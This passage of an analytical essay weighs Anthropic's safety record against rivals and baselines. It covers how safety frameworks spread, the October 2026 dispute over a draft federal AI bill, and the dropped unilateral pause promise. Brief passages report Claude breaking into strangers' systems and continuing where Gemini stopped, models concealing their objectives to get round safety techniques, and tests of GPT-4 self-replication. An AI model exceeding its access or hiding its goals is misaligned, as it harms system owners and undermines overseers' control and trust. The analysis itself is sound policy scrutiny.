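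The benefit is smaller if the danger comes mainly from the least careful company. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models, and they allowed help with developing attacks on software. Anyone can download the model, so its users do not need a more careful lab's permission. If open models trail by about half a year, a leading lab can keep a dangerous ability scarce for about that long by withholding its own model.

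### Which date to use

Anyone judging a lab's record should compare each decision, including the decision to found the lab, with the field as it stood at the time. Someone defending Anthropic's founding cannot cite Moonshot or xAI as proof that others would have done the work anyway, since neither existed in 2021 and the race that Anthropic joined may have helped lead to their founding. A critic of a release in late 2026 cannot assume that cancelling it would delay AI by years, although removing a major lab might have done so when there were only two or three.

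Anthropic's founding should be judged partly by its later effects, so the right comparison is with how the world would have developed from 2021 without the company. Removing Anthropic only from the world of 2026 leaves every rival it attracted in place, which makes the founding look less harmful than it was.

This also prevents double counting. Suppose a lab's founding drew in two rivals and brought AGI forward by two years, as in one row of the table. Those two years count against the founding. When the lab later decides whether to pause, the rivals already exist, so counting the two years against that decision as well would count them twice. The lab can truthfully say that its pause would now achieve little, although it created that constraint itself.

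Founders should also be judged separately on what they could have known. In 2021 nobody could have named the companies that would follow ChatGPT, but it was easy to predict that a well-funded competitor to OpenAI would encourage others. A standing policy should be judged again whenever the lab renews or changes it, because a promise to wait for better safeguards could gain much more time when the nearest rival was a year behind than when it was seven weeks behind.

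## Safety frameworks that spread between rivals

No major AI company had a safety framework before Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Three years later, most leading developers have one, and California law requires it. If Anthropic's example led rivals to write theirs, comparing it with those rivals today understates the difference it made, because the comparison leaves out its effect on them.

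### From one policy to a legal requirement

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
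| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft, around the time of the next summit, in Paris |
| January 2026 | A California law requiring frameworks from large developers takes effect |
| January 2027 | A similar New York law takes effect |

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to be useful. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep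 up with its models' abilities, but it dropped this unilateral commitment in 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels, and to publish their frameworks by the summit in France. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted only three signatories that already had detailed policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

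California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had already called such policies a prototype for regulation. A rival that publishes a framework because the law requires one may therefore still be responding to Anthropic indirectly.

### The assumption of no interference

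Statisticians who compare treated and untreated groups usually assume no interference, meaning that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. This is reasonable for aspirin, since one person's tablet does not affect another person's headache, but it fails for vaccines, because vaccinated people are less likely to infect others. A study that compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people in the same town will understate the vaccine's effect, since the unvaccinated benefit too.

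In symbols, let zᵢ be 1 if firm *i* receives the treatment and 0 if it does not. Here the treatment is having safety as a founding purpose. Firm *i*'s outcome Y could in principle depend on the treatment of all *n* firms, and the assumption removes every treatment except its own:

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Frontier AI companies are linked through their staff, investors, customers and governments. Jan Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and compete with it. A business that buys from two labs can ask one for a safety document that the other already provides. The British government sent the same request to several companies at once.

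Some frameworks even include interference in their rules, so that one developer's safeguards can depend on another's conduct. METR, then called ARC Evals, recognised in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested a clause that would let a developer continue past its own limits if other developers' progress posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that danger. The developer would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI adopted a milder version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

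### How the same gap can hide different effects

Suppose a lab scores 60 for safety and its rival scores 50. The figures are invented. The visible gap is 10, but the lab may have changed the rival's score. Let L be the lab's score, R the rival's actual score, and R₀ the score the rival would have had without the lab's influence. Then

effect on the lab's own conduct = L − R₀ = (L − R) + (R − R₀)

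The first bracket is the visible gap. The second is the contamination, which is positive if the rival copied the lab and negative if competition with the lab made the rival more careless.

| What happened to the rival | Rival alone | Rival now | Lab | Visible gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 50 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| It copied its way up by 15 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| Racing pulled it down by 5 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
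| It copied 15 and lost 5 to racing | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |

An observer who sees only the scores of 60 and 50 cannot tell which row is right.

The last column also assumes that an ordinary profit-driven firm in the lab's place, the replacement baseline, would have scored what the rival would have scored alone. This is easiest to defend when the rival is an ordinary firm with similar resources. Even then, it is doubtful in the racing case. An ordinary firm in the lab's place would have faced the same rival, and competition might have lowered its score by five points too. It would then have scored 50, and the lab's effect would be 10, the same as the visible gap. The correction for racing is therefore justified only to the extent that the lab made the race worse than an ordinary competitor would have. The copying case is different because an ordinary firm would probably have had no framework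 worth copying.

The effects in the table also exclude any change the lab caused in its rival's conduct. If we weight both companies equally and keep the simple assumption, the lab gets credit in the copying case for 25 points of improvement in its own conduct and 15 in the rival's, for a total of 40. In the racing case, the lab's conduct is 5 points better than that of the firm it replaced, but the rival's is 5 points worse, so the total is zero and the industry is no safer.

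### Whether the first framework caused the others

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that it would like all frontier developers to adopt policies like its own, and that this had motivated it to publish. A year later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company's approach to governing risk as "exportable". Rivals could also write their policies with less work, because they could start from a finished example. Amodei told the British summit that he had spent 10–20% of his time for three months on Anthropic's first policy, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs.

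The timing is consistent with imitation. OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic did, and DeepMind published its own five months after OpenAI. A forum writer in early 2024 doubted that OpenAI would have written one if Anthropic had not existed, and wondered whether DeepMind might be next. But the writer added that ARC Evals might have been the reason OpenAI acted.

The frameworks' wording is similar too. In an October 2023 update for the British summit, OpenAI (2023) said it preferred the name Preparedness Framework to Responsible Scaling Policy because capabilities can jump through better algorithms without any increase in scale. OpenAI evidently expected readers to know the other name and ask about it. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three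 months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's first policy had called for tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. DeepMind also planned to hold back development or deployment if safeguards were not ready, though it could instead add other precautions, such as more precise tests.

These similarities do not show that Anthropic was the cause, because it had not invented the idea and credited ARC Evals with originating it. ARC Evals described its version a week after Anthropic published, and said it had been consulting several parties. It pointed readers to discussions of the idea by Anthropic, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

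Donelan asked leading companies that September to publish their safety policies. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all did so by 27 October. The same day, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices. Under this practice, a company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were missing.

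DeepMind's announcement points to this government influence. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) used the British term in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and wrote that the framework built on DeepMind's own research into dangerous capabilities. DeepMind published the framework four days before the Seoul summit. One forum writer was disappointed by how little it contained and hoped that DeepMind had just been rushing to publish before the summit.

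OpenAI also had some of these practices before Anthropic published anything. It had set up a safety board with Microsoft to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability, whose first case was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Before that release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, which it could not do effectively. OpenAI wrote that the board already had some features of a responsible scaling policy, although it dealt only with deployment, not with whether to train a model.

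Government pressure does not fully explain which labs acted first. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon received the same British request and could read the same Anthropic policy, but none of them had a detailed framework by the Seoul summit, and they published theirs around the Paris deadline. Their models were mostly weaker in 2023, which gave them less reason to hurry. Still, the difference in timing suggests that a request and an example were enough for labs with many employees who already feared catastrophe, while ordinary firms waited until they had promised governments a framework by a set date.

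On this evidence, Anthropic probably led OpenAI to publish its framework some months earlier and influenced its form. Its direct effect on DeepMind was probably smaller, and on Meta and xAI smaller still. It may have influenced these companies more through governments, which found it easier to recommend a practice that a leading company had already adopted. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would probably have found another company to adopt a framework first, quite possibly OpenAI, whose model it had already tested.

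The number of frameworks may exaggerate how much safer the rivals became. One participant in a forum debate saw companies being pressured to publish something, but not competing to write a good policy. If so, rivals that copied the format gained fewer safety points than the number of documents suggests, and the true effect is closer to the visible gap.

### Rivals that began with safety aims

OpenAI and DeepMind are flawed stand-ins for an ordinary firm even if Anthropic never influenced them, because both began with safety aims. Both labs also hired people who worried about AI catastrophe, and those people helped write the labs' safety frameworks.

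Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI would have scored 45 without Anthropic's influence and an ordinary firm would have scored 35. Even a perfect correction for what OpenAI copied would credit Anthropic with only 60 − 45 = 15 points, while the replacement baseline gives 60 − 35 = 25. The 10-point difference comes from OpenAI's own safety aims. The figure of 15 is still useful for comparing Anthropic's conduct with that of the lab where many of its staff would otherwise have worked.

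OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Anthropic's founders developed many of their ideas at OpenAI, and Anthropic wrote its policy with help from a group that had already tested GPT-4. Some of Anthropic's 60 points may therefore be due to OpenAI, which makes it hard to say even which firm was treated and which was the comparison.

xAI is not much cleaner as a comparator, since Musk had co-founded OpenAI, and xAI's first team included people from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Among the large American developers, Meta is probably the closest to an ordinary firm on this point. But it took part in the British exercise, signed the Seoul commitments and must now obey the California law, so its present framework is weak evidence of what it would have written by itself.

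### Partial remedies

Knowing the direction of the contamination is useful even if nobody can measure its size. If copying outweighed racing, the visible gap is a minimum estimate of the lab's effect on its own conduct. If racing outweighed copying, the gap is a maximum estimate, though an ordinary competitor might have caused the same race. For safety frameworks, the evidence of copying is much stronger than the evidence of racing, and the safety aims of OpenAI and DeepMind also narrow the gap. Anthropic's lead over them on this measure is therefore probably smaller than its lead over an ordinary firm would have been. For release dates, the opposite could be true. Grades that rank labs against one another have the same problem.

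Firms that had less contact with the lab can also serve as a baseline. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Their record suggests that an ordinary firm might well have published no framework, even after promising governments that it would.

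But these companies' models were further from the frontier than Anthropic's, most had far less money, and three are Chinese companies under a different government. All six had also been exposed to the idea when they signed the Seoul commitments. Firms with the least contact with a leading lab are generally also the least like it, so choosing them to reduce contamination makes the comparison worse in other respects.

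A third method starts with the rival's conduct before the lab could have affected it and adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a rival's score rose from 35 to 50 after the lab published its policy, while a less exposed firm's rose from 20 to 28. If both would otherwise have improved by the same amount, 8 of the rival's 15 points reflect the general trend and 7 reflect the lab's influence. The rival would have reached 43 without that influence, so the lab's effect is 60 − 43 = 17.

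That calculation assumes governments put equal pressure on both firms, whereas the British request went to the leading companies. A suitable "before" period is also hard to find. OpenAI existed for five years before Anthropic, but Dario Amodei joined OpenAI within a year of its founding and later ran its research, so its early caution was partly the work of Anthropic's future founders. And a company's conduct in 2020, when no model could give useful help with a weapon, is weak evidence of what it would have done with the models of 2026.

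Other industries offer comparisons that no AI lab has influenced. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let competitors use its patent, but American carmakers did not fit shoulder belts across their ranges until a federal rule took effect in 1968. This suggests that ordinary firms can be slow to adopt a cheap safety measure even when a rival gives it away. It also supports Amodei's view that voluntary policies should lead to regulation. An ordinary AI firm might do less than the carmakers did, because car buyers had a selfish reason to want seat belts, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers. The history of car safety can support a guess about how ordinary firms behave, but it is not enough to give one a safety score.

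Economists have a more formal method, the synthetic control, which compares the treated unit with a weighted average of comparators. They choose weights, adding up to one, that make the average closely match the treated unit before the treatment, and then measure how far the two diverge afterwards. In the best-known example, Alberto Abadie and two colleagues studied California's 1988 tobacco programme by comparing the state with a weighted average drawn from 38 other states, using nearly two decades of earlier cigarette sales to set the weights.

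The method needs many comparators to distinguish an effect from chance. Researchers repeat the calculation for each comparator as if it had been the treated one, then check whether the real case's result is unusually extreme. If California's result is the most extreme of 39, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 39, or about 2.6%. With only Anthropic and five rivals, the probability of Anthropic's result being the most extreme by luck is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

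Combining rivals into a weighted average does not remove contamination either. If copying raised each of the five rivals' scores by 15 points, the average will also be 15 points too high, whatever the weights. There is also no record for choosing the weights, because Anthropic was founded with safety as a purpose and so has no earlier period for the average to match.

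## Free and forced choices in the October 2026 dispute over Anthropic

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly circulating a draft federal AI law in Congress. Several people who usually campaign for AI laws disliked its terms, and Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI safety legislation, asked what sort of company Anthropic really is and listed nine of its actions that he thought contradicted its safety mission. Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions from the past year that he said had served safety at a high commercial cost.

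### The two lists

Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's items. Anthropic had:

- set up a team to design its own chips
- signed computing deals worth $500 billion
- let Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks
- spent heavily on computing power to speed up its own AI research
- dropped its promise to pause alone if it could not show that the risks were under control
- written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on models used only inside the company
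- told Congress that the incidents in which Claude broke into strangers' systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a letter it later backed away from
- commented, after AI companies signed a White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place"
- shared the draft bill, which would override significant parts of state law

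Amodei's list, as Mowshowitz summarised it, also had nine items. Anthropic had:

- supported SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks
- filtered requests about biology very strictly
- delayed its Mythos model
- published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude
- supported export controls
- refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies
- published long reports on its models
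- given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the changes to the safety policies as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He argued that much of the rest follows from Anthropic's years-old strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". In this strategy, a lab raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that careful development is possible, and in his experience this works far better when the lab is at the frontier.

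Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had sacrificed a good deal in the cases Amodei cited, and he did not suspect a hidden scheme behind any of them. But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company's decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He concluded that even the best available company may not be good enough. In a shorter verdict in *AI #191*, he called Amodei's reply better than the company's earlier explanations but still found the situation troubling.

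If the company could not have avoided an action, it deserves less credit for the sacrifice or less blame for the offence, so adding up the items on each side would settle little.

### Four questions

A choice is constrained when every alternative would have cost the lab its place at the frontier, its funding or its legal standing. Few real decisions are wholly free or wholly constrained, but four questions help to place them:

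1. Was there an alternative that would have kept the lab competitive?
2. Did any rival under the same pressure choose otherwise?
3. What would the alternative have cost, as a share of the lab's revenue or of its lead over the next lab?
4. Did the pressure follow from an earlier free choice of the lab's own?

Whether a choice was free or constrained matters most under the replacement baseline, which compares Anthropic with an ordinary profit-driven firm in its position. That firm would have faced the same constraints and made the same constrained choices, so those choices show no difference between the two. When Amodei calls the chips and the computing deals ordinary business, he denies that they deserve blame but also concedes that they earn Anthropic no credit on this comparison. Constrained choices still count under the absence baseline, because they are among the effects of the lab's existence.

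None of the four questions requires knowing whether Amodei and his colleagues are sincere, because a leader's sincerity does not determine whether a free choice is good.

| Decision | Competitive alternative | Rivals | Cost of the alternative | Self-created pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing deals | Somewhat smaller or shorter deals | Those with far less computing power trail by months | Probably months of lead | Partly | Mostly constrained |
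| Computing power for AI research | Limits on its use | No leading lab is known to abstain | Perhaps weeks of lead per model | Partly | Mostly constrained |
| Draft federal bill | A stronger bill, or none | Circulated no comparable bill | Little revenue, some political risk | Slightly | Free |
| Letter to Congress | A fuller account | Google also denied misalignment | Some embarrassment | Partly | Free |
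| Support for SB 53 | Silence | Other large firms had not endorsed it | None; silence was cheaper | No | Free |
| Chinese-owned customers | Continued sales | Had no such ownership rule | None; sales would have raised revenue by 6–10% | No | Free |

### Computing deals and research

Calvin's $500 billion now looks low. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing to put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate he gave for the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) described two of the deals. The ten-year agreement with Amazon commits Anthropic to at least $110 billion. Anthropic will also pay SpaceXAI, the rival lab that Elon Musk started as xAI, up to $120.5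 billion over terms running into 2029.

Anthropic could hardly have stayed at the frontier without spending roughly this much. Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders on far smaller budgets, but a lab at the front would have no leader to learn from.

Anthropic had more choice over the size and terms of the last hundred billion dollars. It could have signed shorter contracts or bought somewhat less, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of its lead it would have lost. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm writing before the filing, noted that either side could end the SpaceX contract at 90 days' notice. If that clause survived the later amendments, the contract binds Anthropic less than the $120.5 billion figure suggests. The clause would also let SpaceX, a competitor, withdraw the chips at the same notice, and PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would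 cost $3–5 billion.

The computing power Anthropic uses to speed up its own research is harder to judge because the amount is not public. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the prospectus centers on "closing the loop", meaning that each model helps build a better successor, and Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*, an AFP report in Romanian, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

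A lab has an interest in telling investors that its plan is necessary, but the claim is plausible when a typical lead lasts about seven weeks. Delaying each new model by two weeks would use up more than a quarter of that lead, and the delays would add up if each model speeds the development of the next.

Anthropic had more freedom over how it used AI in research than over whether to use it. It could have reserved a fixed share of its computing power for safety work, or required people to check certain kinds of changes. Amodei conceded in November, according to Antena 3, that the industry may have to limit AI systems that design their successors, and that letting Claude do this alone would not be safe. He did not say where the limit should be. Leaving it open creates a safety risk as well as a commercial one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the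 company's warning that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work.

### The draft bill

Under the draft, developers of the most powerful models would have to test them, publish safety frameworks and submit to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The dispute was mainly about two other parts. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported that the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act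 on its own. The second disputed part would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length Calvin's objection that these two parts combine badly. States would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model, including through their own courts. The federal government would keep that power, but would have to show in detail why nothing short of suspension could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but the bill has no matching instruction about the harm of doing nothing. Calvin thought a court might find it harder to stop a dangerous model under this bill than under existing law.

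Others were less severe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier labs had. But he thought its powers to write new rules and to shut models down in an emergency were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. He said one good reason for the difference was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse both powers.

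Anthropic had reason to worry about that. In 2026 the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon work and later made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The suspension was long compared with a seven-week lead.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement, which Mowshowitz answered point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft put the company's June policy framework into legal language, that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that its damage threshold came from California law. He also said it would let a court halt a model used only inside a lab, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement on earlier rules. Cimino defended overriding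 state law by saying that some members of Congress will not vote for AI rules unless the bill limits regulation somewhere. He compared the court procedure to the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that under that law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the company and hear arguments later.

Cimino is probably right about Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan's own June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, it required audits by licensed auditors every six months and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Although the votes in Congress limit what can pass, Anthropic was still free to ask for more. It could also have asked for nothing, as its competitors apparently did,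 without losing a customer.

Anthropic's earlier positions show how much room it had to choose. According to Dunya News' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei objected to the ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would stop the states from acting and leave no national policy in their place. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed there. Alex Bores, a New York politician, pointed out that the draft did not meet that condition.

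Fear of an abusive president could justify requiring a judge, and perhaps a high standard of proof for a long suspension, but not barring the states from suspending a model or telling the judge to weigh only the developer's losses. Anthropic had better alternatives on both points, and within days of the leak Cimino promised to revise the part on state powers. A company under real compulsion could not have offered that so quickly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) rightly calls the text an early, private draft. That reduces the harm it did, but not Anthropic's freedom in writing it.

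### The letter, SB 53 and the Chinese customers

Competition did not force Anthropic to word its letter to Congress as it did. Anthropic could have said that faulty test settings gave Claude access to real systems and that what Claude did with that access was also concerning. Google described its own incident similarly, but by its account Gemini had stopped, while Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly continued.

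The prospectus confirms that Anthropic could have been more candid. In it, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and cited the summer's incidents as an example of what autonomous systems can do. Securities law gives a company strong reasons to disclose such risks to people buying its shares. There is less legal pressure on a letter to Congress, so the letter is better evidence of what Anthropic chooses to say when it has more latitude.

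Support for SB 53 was a free choice that counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. It was the first major technology company to endorse the bill, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic backs California's SB 53 AI bill*, so silence was clearly an option. Complying was a small burden, because the bill largely turned the leading labs' existing voluntary commitments into law. The political risk was greater. Amodei described the endorsement as perilous for the company at the time, and a month later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that suited it. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

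The rule on Chinese-owned companies has the clearest cost. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to firms more than half owned by companies from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those firms operate. Amodei wrote the next month that no other frontier company had such a rule, and he later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, without saying over what period. If the loss was $300–500 million a year, it equaled 6–10% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate when it adopted the rule, which was just over $5 billion. At the revenue rate of the third quarter of 2026, the same sum would be less than 1%.

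That percentage may overstate the sacrifice, because the rule also makes it harder for Chinese labs to train their models on Claude's answers, and it pleased officials in Washington who want to keep American AI from China. But some of those customers would have grown, so the revenue lost by 2026 may be well above the original figure. Whether the rule improved safety depends on the disputed view that the world is safer if American companies keep their lead, but the choice was free and costly even if that view is wrong.

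### Why spending binds more than lobbying

Computing power goes directly into the product, so if one lab buys less of it, customers can see the difference in the next model and move to another supplier. Taking a position on a bill doesn't change the product, though it requires staff time and can lose the lab goodwill among politicians. Disclosure is usually similar, since few businesses would leave a supplier for describing an accident more fully.

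There are exceptions. A lab can lose a lot by taking an unpopular political position if the government can suspend its best models. Publishing details of a training method can help rivals, and publishing a security flaw can help attackers. Securities rules may also restrict what a company says. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic declined to comment on its prospectus because of the quiet period before its listing.

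Large spending has a second effect, which Calvin's list brings out. It turns later decisions that would have been free into constrained ones. Let R be a lab's yearly revenue and F the bills it has to pay whatever happens. The largest share of revenue that it can give up without making a loss is

(R − F) / R

A hypothetical lab with revenue of 100 and fixed bills of 40 can give up 60% of its revenue for safety without making a loss. If it then signs contracts that raise its bills to 90, it can give up only 10%. A safeguard that costs 20% of revenue, which the lab could have afforded before the contracts, would now cause a loss. The lab can truthfully say that it cannot afford the safeguard, but it created that constraint by signing the contracts.

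Anthropic's real figures are closer to the second case. It expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is ready, and its Amazon commitment averages at least $11 billion a year. Together these are over 70% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. Revenue is growing fast, but the plan depends on that growth continuing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%. Giving up a tenth of its revenue, the upper estimate for the Chinese customers' share in 2025, would have removed nearly all of that margin.

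Fundraising can also ease the constraint, at least for a time. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The reported loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting revaluation of notes as the share price rose. With that much money, the company could survive a slow year. The claim that it cannot afford a particular safety measure is therefore weaker today than the size of its contracts suggests, but it will become stronger as payments come due.

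People disagree about how far back to trace a self-created constraint. The first of the four questions rests on the assumption that the lab wants to remain competitive. Amodei would accept that, since he thinks the race to the top depends on being at the frontier. Someone who rejects the strategy will regard the computing deals as entirely self-created, because Anthropic chose in 2021 to build frontier models at all. That choice should count when judging the founding, not when judging each contract.

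### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic has left itself little room to blame shareholders for decisions it does not want to defend, as listed companies often do. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

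Public shareholders will therefore have no real say in how the company is run, as the Los Angeles Times complained. But the arrangement also lets the founders refuse a profitable plan without fear that investors will replace them. The remaining pressures come from the computing contracts, from employees whose shares are part of their pay, and from the need to raise more money later. The trust may not add much restraint. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thought its members were better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety.

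Investors learn less about when Anthropic would put its mission ahead of profit. The company uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times' count, but gives no assurance that it will achieve that purpose. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also told investors that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. That at least makes clear that investors should not expect the company to pause alone.

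Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had $131 billion available, so it did not need the listing to pay that year's bills. It seems to have been fairly free to choose the timing, though its $800 billion in commitments would probably have led it to go public before long.

### Whether belief in its own safety gives Anthropic a licence

In June 2026 Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter *Stratechery*, offered an explanation that would cover many of the items on both lists. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) starts from two apparent contradictions. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release, then two months later released Fable, a version with added safeguards. And when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both, the company objected, even though an official was doing roughly what Anthropic says governments should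 be able to do.

Thompson thought both actions made commercial sense. AI labs lose billions on models that cheaper competitors soon imitate, so a lab that wants to last has to make itself hard to replace. In his view, Anthropic differs from other labs in how it justifies such decisions. Its belief in its own commitment to safety lets it favour its business aggressively, because if the safest developer ought to lead, whatever helps that developer also seems to help safety.

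Amodei's reply to Calvin also answers Thompson. He accepts that commercial success serves the mission, but says the company has repeatedly given up money and political support for safety, which would be unexpected if the mission were only a licence to do business. The Chinese sales rule and the refusal of the Pentagon's demands both support his claim. According to Edser in *PC Gamer*, a contract worth up to $200 million was at stake in the refusal. Thompson could answer that such sacrifices build a reputation that Anthropic profits from. But if profitable decisions and sacrifices both confirm his theory, neither can test it.

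The draft bill is a better test, because Anthropic was free to choose and its commercial interest conflicted with what most safety advocates wanted. Anthropic favoured its own protection in the draft, as Thompson would have predicted. The journalist Kelsey Piper read it similarly, concluding that Anthropic was above all terrified of a government able to stop it at short notice. By early December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei had published a second essay on slowing the frontier, with five elements he wants in AI legislation. If Anthropic's next draft lets a court stop a dangerous model before hearing the arguments, Thompson's theory will have failed in the case where the company was most free to act as he predicted.

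## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone

One item on Calvin's list concerns a comparison with rivals that Anthropic wrote into its own rules. Until 24 February 2026, the company promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that day, promises to delay a model for safety only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors are being careful too. This replaced an absolute standard with one that depends on what other developers do.

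### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the change. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and matched them to safeguards. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic would also pause training on any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

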